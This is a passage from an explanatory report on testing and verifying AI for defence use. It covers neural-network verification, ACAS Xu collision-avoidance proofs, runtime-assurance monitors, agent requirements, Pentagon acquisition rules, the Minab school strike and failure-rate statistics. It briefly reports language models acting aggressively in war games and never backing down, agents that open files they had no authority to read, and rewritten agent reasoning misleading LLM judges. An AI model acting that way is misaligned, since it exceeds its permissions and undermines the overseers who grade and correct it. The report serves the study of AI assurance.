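The simplest proofs pass whole ranges of numbers through the network. For example, a single unit might subtract one input, x2, from another, x1, and then apply the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If x1 can be anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 anywhere in [0.1, 0.3], the smallest possible difference is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output y = ReLU(x1 − x2) lies in [0.1, 0.5]. If the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.55, these two subtractions prove that it holds for every pair of inputs in these ranges.

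These bounds can be much too wide. Suppose the next unit computes y − y, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of y, not the fact that both terms are the same number. It subtracts the largest value from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, which gives [−0.4, 0.4]. A verifier using these bounds could not prove that the output stays below 0.2, even though it does. Real networks seldom subtract a number from itself, but their units all depend on the same inputs, so the bounds gain excess width from layer to layer.

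A better verifier keeps more information, for example by writing each bound as a formula in x1 and x2, so that the two terms cancel. It can also cut the ranges of x1 and x2 in half and check the four smaller boxes separately. In each box, y varies by only 0.2, so the bound on y − y shrinks to [−0.2, 0.2]. More cuts tighten the bound further, but halving the range of each of n inputs makes 2ⁿ boxes. Many verifiers instead split on whether each ReLU unit passes its input on or outputs zero, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

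*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. When such a verifier reports a proof, the requirement holds, but sometimes it returns no answer.

### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to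 either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn. Because the inputs are few and each has a physical meaning, engineers could write real requirements for the networks, which is rare for neural networks.

The verification tool Reluplex was used to check aircraft collision-avoidance networks against ten written requirements. It proved that none of the 42 networks tested on one requirement ever advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. It also proved that the one network covered by a second requirement advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It ran out of time on another requirement. In one case it found an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

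In the most instructive result, 35 networks broke the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never come out as the worst option when an intruder is distant and slower. The engineers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Perhaps the requirement was wrong, but a sceptic could say that the engineers relaxed it because the system failed it, and the proof doesn't show which description is fairer.

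The ten requirements each concerned one piece of advice at one moment. None required the system to avoid a collision, which depends on a series of pieces of advice and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole loop of advice and movement was safe. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to make the number of cases finite. Then they worked backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, to check whether ordinary flight could lead to it. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which favoured the system.

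The proof failed, usually within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the failures on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In one case the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back toward that path. They obtained proofs only for the rounded version at restricted speeds. One proof covered a drone flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and another fixed the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. With the drone at 964 feet per second, they found another collision.

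Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. For encounters in which the aircraft's heights were converging, a batch of 1.5 million simulations found 0.07 collisions on average, or about one in every 14 batches. The networks were an early prototype, so these results don't show that a system in service is unsafe. Proofs that include the aircraft's motion are also possible for simpler designs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports such proofs for two notional systems inspired by early versions of the real ones.

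### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. In each case, the verifier gets a network, a requirement and a time limit, and must return either a proof or a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with about two minutes allowed for each. In 2017, checking just one of the ten ACAS Xu requirements took about 110 hours of computing.

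The counterexamples are useful in themselves. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, the winning tool found altered images that broke the requirement in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved that the requirement held in any of them. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such image classifier labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66% as both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 of the brightness scale. When the developers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8/255, those figures fell to 57% and 35%.

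A verifier is itself a program, so it can be wrong. The fourth-placed tool returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner returned one. None were listed for the runner-up, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The organisers eventually want every verifier to output proofs that other programs can check.

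The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers), and the winner proved all 18 requirements set for that network. Developers rarely publish the sizes of frontier models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. This comparison understates the gap, because the 138-million-parameter network is an image classifier of fairly simple design. Language models use a more complicated design, the transformer, and the two networks in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

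Systems that process text are also difficult to verify because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026). With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten items long. A verifier can cover slightly altered images with one set of bounds because they form a continuous range. Texts don't form such a range, and a small edit can reverse their meaning, as when two added letters turn "the convoy is armed" into "the convoy is unarmed". A proof about text therefore needs a more orderly set of inputs, such as all reports that fit a fixed template.

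Verification has produced partial results for systems that use language models. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny network then classifies the list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in 662. But the proofs cover only the tiny network, not the language model that feeds it, and a counterexample is a list of numbers that may not match any real sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies some of the attention calculations, which determine how words bear on one another, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but this is not enough to infer what GPT-2 will write.

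Two former White House cyber officials, Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, expect far more from proof. In Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), they argue that a proof guarantees a system's behaviour in all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined". Their best example is a quadcopter whose flight software researchers proved secure for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and which expert hackers then failed to break into. But people wrote that software line by line, and the researchers could state precisely what an intruder must not be able to do. The ACAS Xu proofs held for the requirements that people had thought to write, but the collisions arose in cases those requirements did not cover.

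### Runtime assurance

When engineers cannot verify a controller, they can sometimes verify a simpler system that monitors it. Under runtime assurance, the complex, unverified controller flies the aircraft while a small monitor checks many times a second whether a simple backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe from its present position. The monitor switches to the backup when waiting any longer would leave the backup unable to do so.

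Suppose an aircraft must never go below a minimum altitude. If it is descending at speed v, it loses v × t of height during the time t that the backup takes to respond, then v²/2a as the backup pulls up with a steady upward acceleration a. At 100 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, the total is 50 + 250 = 300 metres, so the monitor must act while the aircraft is at least 300 metres above that altitude. This calculation depends on the aircraft and the backup, not on the neural network, so engineers could retrain the network without redoing it. Since 2014, F-16s have carried a ground-collision system that works on this principle, with the human pilot as the unverified controller.

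The US Air Force has flown AI under similar supervision on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 converted into a test aircraft. In 2023, AI agents flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, as part of a DARPA programme. The aircraft's software monitors a set of flight limits and returns control to the pilots on board when the agent exceeds one, and the pilots can also switch the agent off. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, which they could hardly have done if every change had needed full certification. The pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights, though 21 flights are far too few to show that a dangerous failure is rare.

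A monitor can enforce only limits it can measure. It can compare the aircraft's height with a set minimum, but it cannot detect that the agent is chasing the wrong aircraft or that a manoeuvre within every limit is tactically foolish. If the altimeter reads too high, even a perfectly verified monitor will act too late. Its calculations also rest on assumptions about other aircraft, and an opponent may turn harder than the engineers allowed for.

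The method also needs a safe fallback. An aircraft with height to spare can pull up, and the X-62A can return control to a pilot. A missile-defence system with eight seconds left may have no safe option, because firing and holding fire can both kill people.

### Writing requirements for a language model or agent

The same approach works for part of what a language model or agent does. Ordinary software between the model and the outside world can enforce some requirements whatever the model produces. The table lists requirements that an agency might write for an agent that summarises intercepted messages.

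| Requirement | Can software check it every time? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the message archive but write only to its own folder | Yes, through access permissions | It writes a false summary in the right folder |
| Each summary gives the sender and date and has at most 200 words | Yes, with a short program | The format is right and the content wrong |
| The agent makes at most 20 tool calls per request and sends nothing without a person's approval | Yes, in the software that runs the tools | People approve without reading |
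| Every name in the summary occurs in the original message | Mostly, though spelling variants and translation cause errors | The summary attaches the name to the wrong act |
| The summary omits nothing the analyst needs | No | Testers have to rely on people's judgement |

Engineers can verify the first three with established methods, whatever the model's size, because they are checking conventional software. They still have to consider permissions in combination, because an agent that can both read secret files and send messages can leak secrets, even if either permission would be safe without the other. The written requirement therefore has to cover the sequence of actions, for example by prohibiting outside messages once the agent has opened a secret file.

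An agency can make the last row checkable by collecting 500 messages, having analysts mark what each summary must contain, and requiring a score of 98%. The 500 messages then become the requirement, which is the same problem as with the truck detector. This may well be the best available option, as long as nobody mistakes the score for a guarantee about next month's messages.

### Where the Pentagon's requirements get lost

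Programme office staff have to put such requirements into documents that bind a contractor. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon's rules help them do this. The Pentagon directs most custom software through its software acquisition pathway, which replaces long lists of fixed requirements with frequent releases and regular contact with users. Lugo and Davis invent a programme called Targeting AI, which combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and compare it with an invented conventional flight-planning program.

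One of the two researchers, who has worked in defence acquisition, followed both programmes through the planning phase and judged how much guidance the rules gave on five concerns. For Targeting AI, the rules gave explicit guidance on testing and assurance, but only partial guidance on data, on cybersecurity and traceability, on managing the system after fielding, and on human oversight. The same rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner.

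Even the good result on testing depends on which documents an office reads. The core instructions call for a test strategy, but most of the AI-specific advice, such as how to set a passing standard for a system whose outputs vary, is in supplementary CDAO guidance. An office that overlooked that guidance could write a test strategy suited to ordinary software and still comply with the core instructions.

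On the other four concerns, general policies tend not to become specific requirements in the documents that a programme must produce. Department policy calls for human oversight, but no mandatory planning document has to show that an operator can override the system. Programmes must plan for data, but they need not specify where the training data came from or how accurate the labels must be. No rule sets how far performance may fall before someone has to retrain the model or authorise it again, so an office could treat a new model as a routine software update. The rules also do not clearly require a record linking each release to its data and weights. Without one, someone investigating a bad recommendation might be unable to tell whether a software break-in or corrupted training data caused it. Lugo and Davis propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, in which the planning documents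 would have to cover these points.

They studied documents and an invented programme and relied on one person's judgements, so they cannot show that real offices leave these requirements out. They also warn that the findings may apply less to simpler products such as GenAI.mil. However, GAO's survey found mismatches between projects' requirements and the Responsible AI tenets, which suggests that some offices do omit such requirements.

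Lugo and Davis collected their documents in November 2025, two months before Hegseth created the Barrier Removal Board. The advice on testing AI was never mandatory, so an office that wanted to move quickly could skip it without a waiver from the board.

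## Validation: checking that a system does its job in real conditions

Testers validate a system by checking whether it meets its users' needs in the field. A system can fail this check even after passing every verification test, because those tests compare it with the written requirements.

Suppose an agency verifies that its message summariser keeps 98% of the facts that analysts marked as important. The analysts receive 3,000 messages a day and have time to read 300, so they most need to know which 300 to read. The summariser produces 3,000 accurate summaries in no particular order, and the analysts may not reach the one about tomorrow's attack because it is number 2,140. The vendor has met the specification, but the agency should have specified a system that identifies which messages to read first.

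A system that does well in testing can still perform poorly on the mission for three main reasons. Testers may have measured a different task from the one users need done. Conditions in the field may differ from those in the test data. Testers may also have examined the model alone, when users will work with it connected to data feeds, tools and other people.

### When the test measures something else

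A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Giving every model the same tasks makes them easy to compare, but the scores predict performance on a mission only as far as the tasks resemble it. A model that scores 90% on multiple-choice questions about military doctrine can usually pick the right answer out of four, but a planner has to come up with the options and notice when the doctrine doesn't fit.

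War games more closely resemble the work a system would do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models bluffed and reasoned about each other's intentions, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on some actions and could be more aggressive. Their choices also depended on whether the researchers asked them for a decision directly or first had them simulate a discussion among the players.

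These experiments are a reason not to put a model in charge of responding to a crisis. They are weaker evidence about a model that drafts options for a human staff, which is closer to what the Pentagon has announced. War games also have no known correct answers, since the experts may be wrong too. The companies have since replaced the models used in both experiments, so an agency would have to repeat the experiments on the model it plans to use.

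Measures of output can mislead in the same way. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI systems in the Iran war largely performed their tasks as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that the military mainly uses its targeting systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. These systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory, and Feldstein thinks leaders have confused striking more targets with winning. It would be unfair to judge targeting software by whether it wins a war, but testers could count how many targets were correct, which Stanley's figures left out, and how many civilians were harmed.

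*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces made early use of AI in targeting. It found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. The Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effects of the two changes. The findings still count against claims that the technology has already made strikes safer, since those claims also need outcome data.

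### Robustness to changed conditions

A model learns whatever patterns help it in training, including accidental ones. If every truck in the training pictures is on a dry road, a truck detector may partly rely on the contrast between the truck and the dust, a contrast that disappears in snow.

The best-known public figures on military image recognition come from a December 2021 Defense One report on an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Its developers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When they gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result does not show which one caused the failure.

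Soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, according to Corps figures that Bloomberg reported in February 2024. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Vision models have improved a great deal since then, so Maven's figures are not a fair estimate for a system bought today, but an agency would still need to test the new system in snow.

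The Air Force program's overconfidence was arguably worse than its errors, because analysts can't use a detector's confidence scores to choose which pictures to check by hand if the score is 90% for every picture. Testers should therefore record both a model's confidence and its accuracy in each condition.

Four kinds of weather, five of terrain, three sensor angles and two times of day make 120 combinations of conditions. Testers can cover every pair of conditions, such as snow with forest or night with a steep angle, in about 20 well-chosen tests, because each test covers several pairs. These tests will catch a detector that fails in snowy forest, but they may miss one that fails only in snowy forest at night.

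### Testing the system around the model

Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the right document, but its search tool finds that document only 80% of the time. If the model can't answer without the document, the whole system is right about 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the time. A vendor who reports 95% is accurately describing the model, but not the whole system. Users may then catch some of the system's errors or add their own.

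The National Academies committee distinguished three kinds of AI by how much surrounds the algorithm. An element, such as a route planner, is a single component that engineers can test largely in isolation. An independent system, such as Project Maven, combines one or more elements with an interface, so testers also have to examine how the parts work together. In a joint cognitive system, such as a pilot and an aircraft, neither the person nor the machine could do the job alone, so testers have to evaluate them as a team. The committee warned that adding a chatbot to an ordinary system may lead people to expect the software to act as a teammate when it can't.

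### How an operational test works

According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office checks that each test plan covers the environments and threats the system will meet, uses production-representative equipment and yields enough data for a credible judgement. A common reason for DOT&E to approve a plan with conditions is that the plan neglects some environments, such as the arctic or the tropics.

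To validate a tool that helps analysts check proposed targets, testers could recruit 40 ordinary analysts rather than the vendor's engineers, who know which questions the tool handles well. Half the analysts would use the tool and half would use current methods. The two groups would then swap methods for a new set of cases, so that a few unusually good analysts could not decide the result. Testers should compare the tool with current methods because, as the National Academies committee pointed out, users will judge an AI system against what they had before.

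The testers take cases from real archives, with their contradictory reports, missing dates and old photographs, and choose ones where later evidence showed what was true. A second team plays the enemy by setting up decoys, moving launchers after a satellite has passed and planting false reports. When one trick fails, the team tries another, so the test can adapt to the system in a way that a fixed set of test pictures cannot.

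Finally, the testers count mission outcomes. Suppose the analysts check 20 sites an hour without the tool and wrongly approve 1% of them, but check 80 an hour with it and wrongly approve 0.5%. The tool halves the error rate but doubles the number of wrong approvals, from 0.2 to 0.4 an hour. A commander with thousands of genuine targets to check may accept that. One with only a few hundred could use the tool to check the same number of sites as before and make half as many mistakes.

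DOT&E also wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, often by survey. A test of this size will reveal common problems but is far too small to rule out rare ones.

### What the Pentagon can test now

In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partially adequate for six and inadequate for four. The reasons for the lower ratings included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, and differences between the systems that testers examined and the ones that units received. DOT&E had enough evidence to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems. It found four effective, four partially effective and three not effective. Over the previous nine years, it had found 53% of systems effective.

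These figures cover trucks, missiles and radars as well as software, and 11 systems are too few to establish a trend. But they show that testing with real users often reveals failures that earlier stages missed, even in equipment that engineers understand well. DOT&E may also see fewer of these failures in future. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled (Military Times, 2026).

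On AI, DOT&E mostly describes what testers lack. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, calls for test networks that link sensors to weapons the way real command networks do, and for a credible simulated range where testers can run the actual hardware and software of autonomous systems. The office also needs staff skilled in software integration and data analytics "to quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". A testing office has an interest in asking for more resources, but these gaps are specific. For instance, without a realistic command network, testers cannot easily check what happens when a targeting tool receives a late or contradictory report from another unit.

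The shortage predates the 30-day target. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI, although DOT&E expected new manuals to help. Late that year, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and collecting users' feedback repeatedly, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

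DOT&E itself supports faster fielding. It proposes to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from the early use of unfinished products. Such data could suit AI well, because real use exposes systems to conditions that nobody thought to test. This approach works only if units record what went wrong, and some failures will happen on real missions.

### Agents in command and control

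Command and control means deciding what military forces should do, telling them, and adjusting as events unfold. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could show that AI agents will work in real conditions. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists in July and August 2026. For each practice, they worked out what testers must assume about a system for the results to apply in the field. They identified eight assumptions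 and concluded that all of them are less reliable for agents.

| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It puts together new actions from the tools it has |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and agents join after the test |
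| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Each step depends on the last, so small differences grow |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes with use while the software version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts that work separately will work together | Agents exchange free text, which each may read differently |
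| A person can supervise the system | It may act too fast, or on too many things at once, for a person to follow |

In one invented scenario, an agent proposes how to reassign military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and it also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "reassignments" and tries only the first will not discover that the agent can propose the second.

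In another scenario, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three assume different positions and timetables, so the conflict appears only when a fourth agent combines them. Human staff officers might have noticed it while talking to each other, but the new system removes those conversations.

Memory causes a subtler problem. An agent that tracks ships carries both sightings and its own guesses from one watch to the next, and the incoming officer cannot tell them apart. The agency could reset the agent to its tested state at every change of watch. That may be worthwhile for some tasks, although the agency would lose the continuity it wanted from the agent.

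Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims. For example, a tester could support a claim that an agent plans supply for up to 20 units, using five named data sources, and never moves a unit assigned to the main attack. A claim that the agent "plans operations reliably" is too broad. The idea comes partly from engineers of driverless cars, who state the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and then test it within those limits. An army will find it harder to stay within such limits because its enemy will try to push it outside them.

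Testers need to grade the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer, because the agent may reach a good plan after opening a file it had no authority to read. Grading these steps by hand is slow, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no such judge did well on every type of task. In another experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged, and this raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Testers therefore have to validate the judge before they rely on its grades.

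Variation between runs of the same system can also hide the effect that testers are looking for. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported effect was smaller than this variation. A tester who runs each version once could easily pick the worse one.

The study's conclusions are mostly inferences from how agents work. It did not test any agents and drew only on public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Its advice to give test evidence an expiry date still seems sound, because an agent with a memory will gradually change after it passes its tests.

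### The Minab school strike

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign against Iran. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, many of them children, while in September IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) put the toll at 123 schoolchildren. At least one American missile struck the school, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026).

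Public evidence establishes the site's history fairly well. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall had appeared between them by 2016. The Washington Post's analysis, carried by The Inquirer (2026), dated the separate entrances to about the same time and found an outdoor play area in imagery from 2017. The school also had its own website.

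Accounts of why the military still treated the site as a target come mostly from unnamed officials. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage, says Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI. An American analyst had reportedly noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. IBTimes UK adds that the Pentagon had cut the staff working to prevent civilian harm.

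Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets did contain warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the warnings concerned the age of a record and staff expected Maven to detect contradictions as well. The accounts could also describe different software.

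A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data and that finding faults in intelligence is not its job, according to 凤凰网.

Some former officials blame people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that the base had probably been on a US target list compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally have rechecked it in the last day or two before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but nobody has established whether they did. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible for a tool whose job is to search for such evidence, but it does not show that Maven had that job.

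The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. Until it does, outsiders cannot say how much Maven contributed to the strike, or whether any language model played a part.

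If the reports about outdated records are right, testing a model on labelled pictures would not have prevented the strike. A detector could have correctly identified a building at those coordinates, but knowing whether it was still military depended on the age of the record, a note in another system and someone's decision to check. Maven could also have met its specification. If Palantir considered stale data to be the military's responsibility while officers expected the software to flag it, each side could have done what it thought was its job without anyone checking whether the record was current.

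This kind of failure can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on databases that did not show its current location. But AI lets a military attack more sites in less time, and somebody still has to review them. If a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing the 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours would have taken 500 hours.

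To look for this fault directly, testers could copy the target database and add 50 sites that had changed from military to civilian use, leaving evidence of the change on public websites or in an unconnected system. Ordinary staff would then process the list at wartime speed, using Maven with all its usual warnings, and the testers would count how many of the 50 were approved for attack. They could repeat the exercise with more reviewers, or with warnings that staff could not dismiss, to see which change removed the most errors.

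## Reliability: how much testing a claim of rare failure needs

Tests with real users can show that a tool usually does its job, but they are too small to show how often it fails badly. Testers have to measure that reliability as a failure rate, such as the probability of failure per request or per hour. The rate means little until they define what counts as a failure and the conditions of use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) called for developers to make their claims of dependability explicit, because no system is dependable in all circumstances.

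### Failure rates and average accuracy

Suppose two summarisers each keep 98% of the important facts in intercepted messages. Both sometimes drop a date, but once in every 10,000 messages the second one also reports an unarmed convoy as armed. Their average accuracy is practically identical, and a test on 500 messages would miss the second summariser's worst fault 95% of the time. Analysts who receive 3,000 messages a day would meet it about every three days. The probability that it occurs at least once on a given day is

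1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are fixed and the randomness comes from the inputs that trigger them. Language models add some randomness of their own, because they usually pick words partly by chance. In both cases, the failure rate depends on the environment as well as the system. If the agency starts intercepting messages in another dialect, the summariser's failure rate may change even though the summariser stays the same.

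### The rule of three

Testers draw n messages at random from real traffic, and the summariser handles them all without a serious failure. If its failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want the highest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above this bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials, not that the tested system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

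To support a claim that the summariser fails less than once in 10,000 messages, testers therefore need about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a failure. A computer can produce that many summaries quickly, but somebody has to check them. If an expert needs ten minutes per summary, checking them all takes 5,000 hours, or about 31 experts working full-time for a 30-day month.

A single failure makes the test longer. If the failure rate is p, the probability of at most one failure in n trials is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is about 4.74. For a failure rate of 0.0001, the testers then need 4.74/0.0001, or about 47,000 trials, and 49 judges.

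| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Expert hours for the clean run | Judges for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 50 | 1, part-time |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 500 | 3 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 5,000 | 31 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 500,000 | about 3,100 |

Testers should decide how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan 30,000 trials and extend the test to 47,000 only when one failure occurs, a system that fails exactly once in 10,000 trials will pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. The test can also reject good systems. One that fails once in 20,000 trials is twice as reliable as the claim requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure.

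The top rows of the table support faster deployment. If human analysts reverse the meaning of one message in 100, then 300 clean trials and 50 hours of checking are enough to support the claim that the summariser does better. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, similarly argued that robot surgeons could reduce risk without being extremely reliable, because human surgeons make mistakes too. They also noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, since a simpler and safer design may leave its users more exposed to the enemy. An agency can gather useful evidence within the Pentagon's 30-day target if its claims are modest.

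### The classic limits

The same arithmetic makes the most demanding claims impractical to test. Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Another approach is to fix bugs as testing reveals them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

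Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. For an observer with no prior opinion about a system, they calculated that after t₀ hours without failure,

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand without one, and only a 9% chance of another 10,000. Testing also had diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

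*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied these methods to driverless cars. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving they were safer, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet.

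Few uses of AI in defence need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. But Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines for safety-critical software that was far simpler than a language model. Under those guidelines, nobody could assume that the software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well engineers had built it.

### Ways to get by with fewer trials

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, replied in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Several methods are meant to cover more cases by adding other evidence to the trials.

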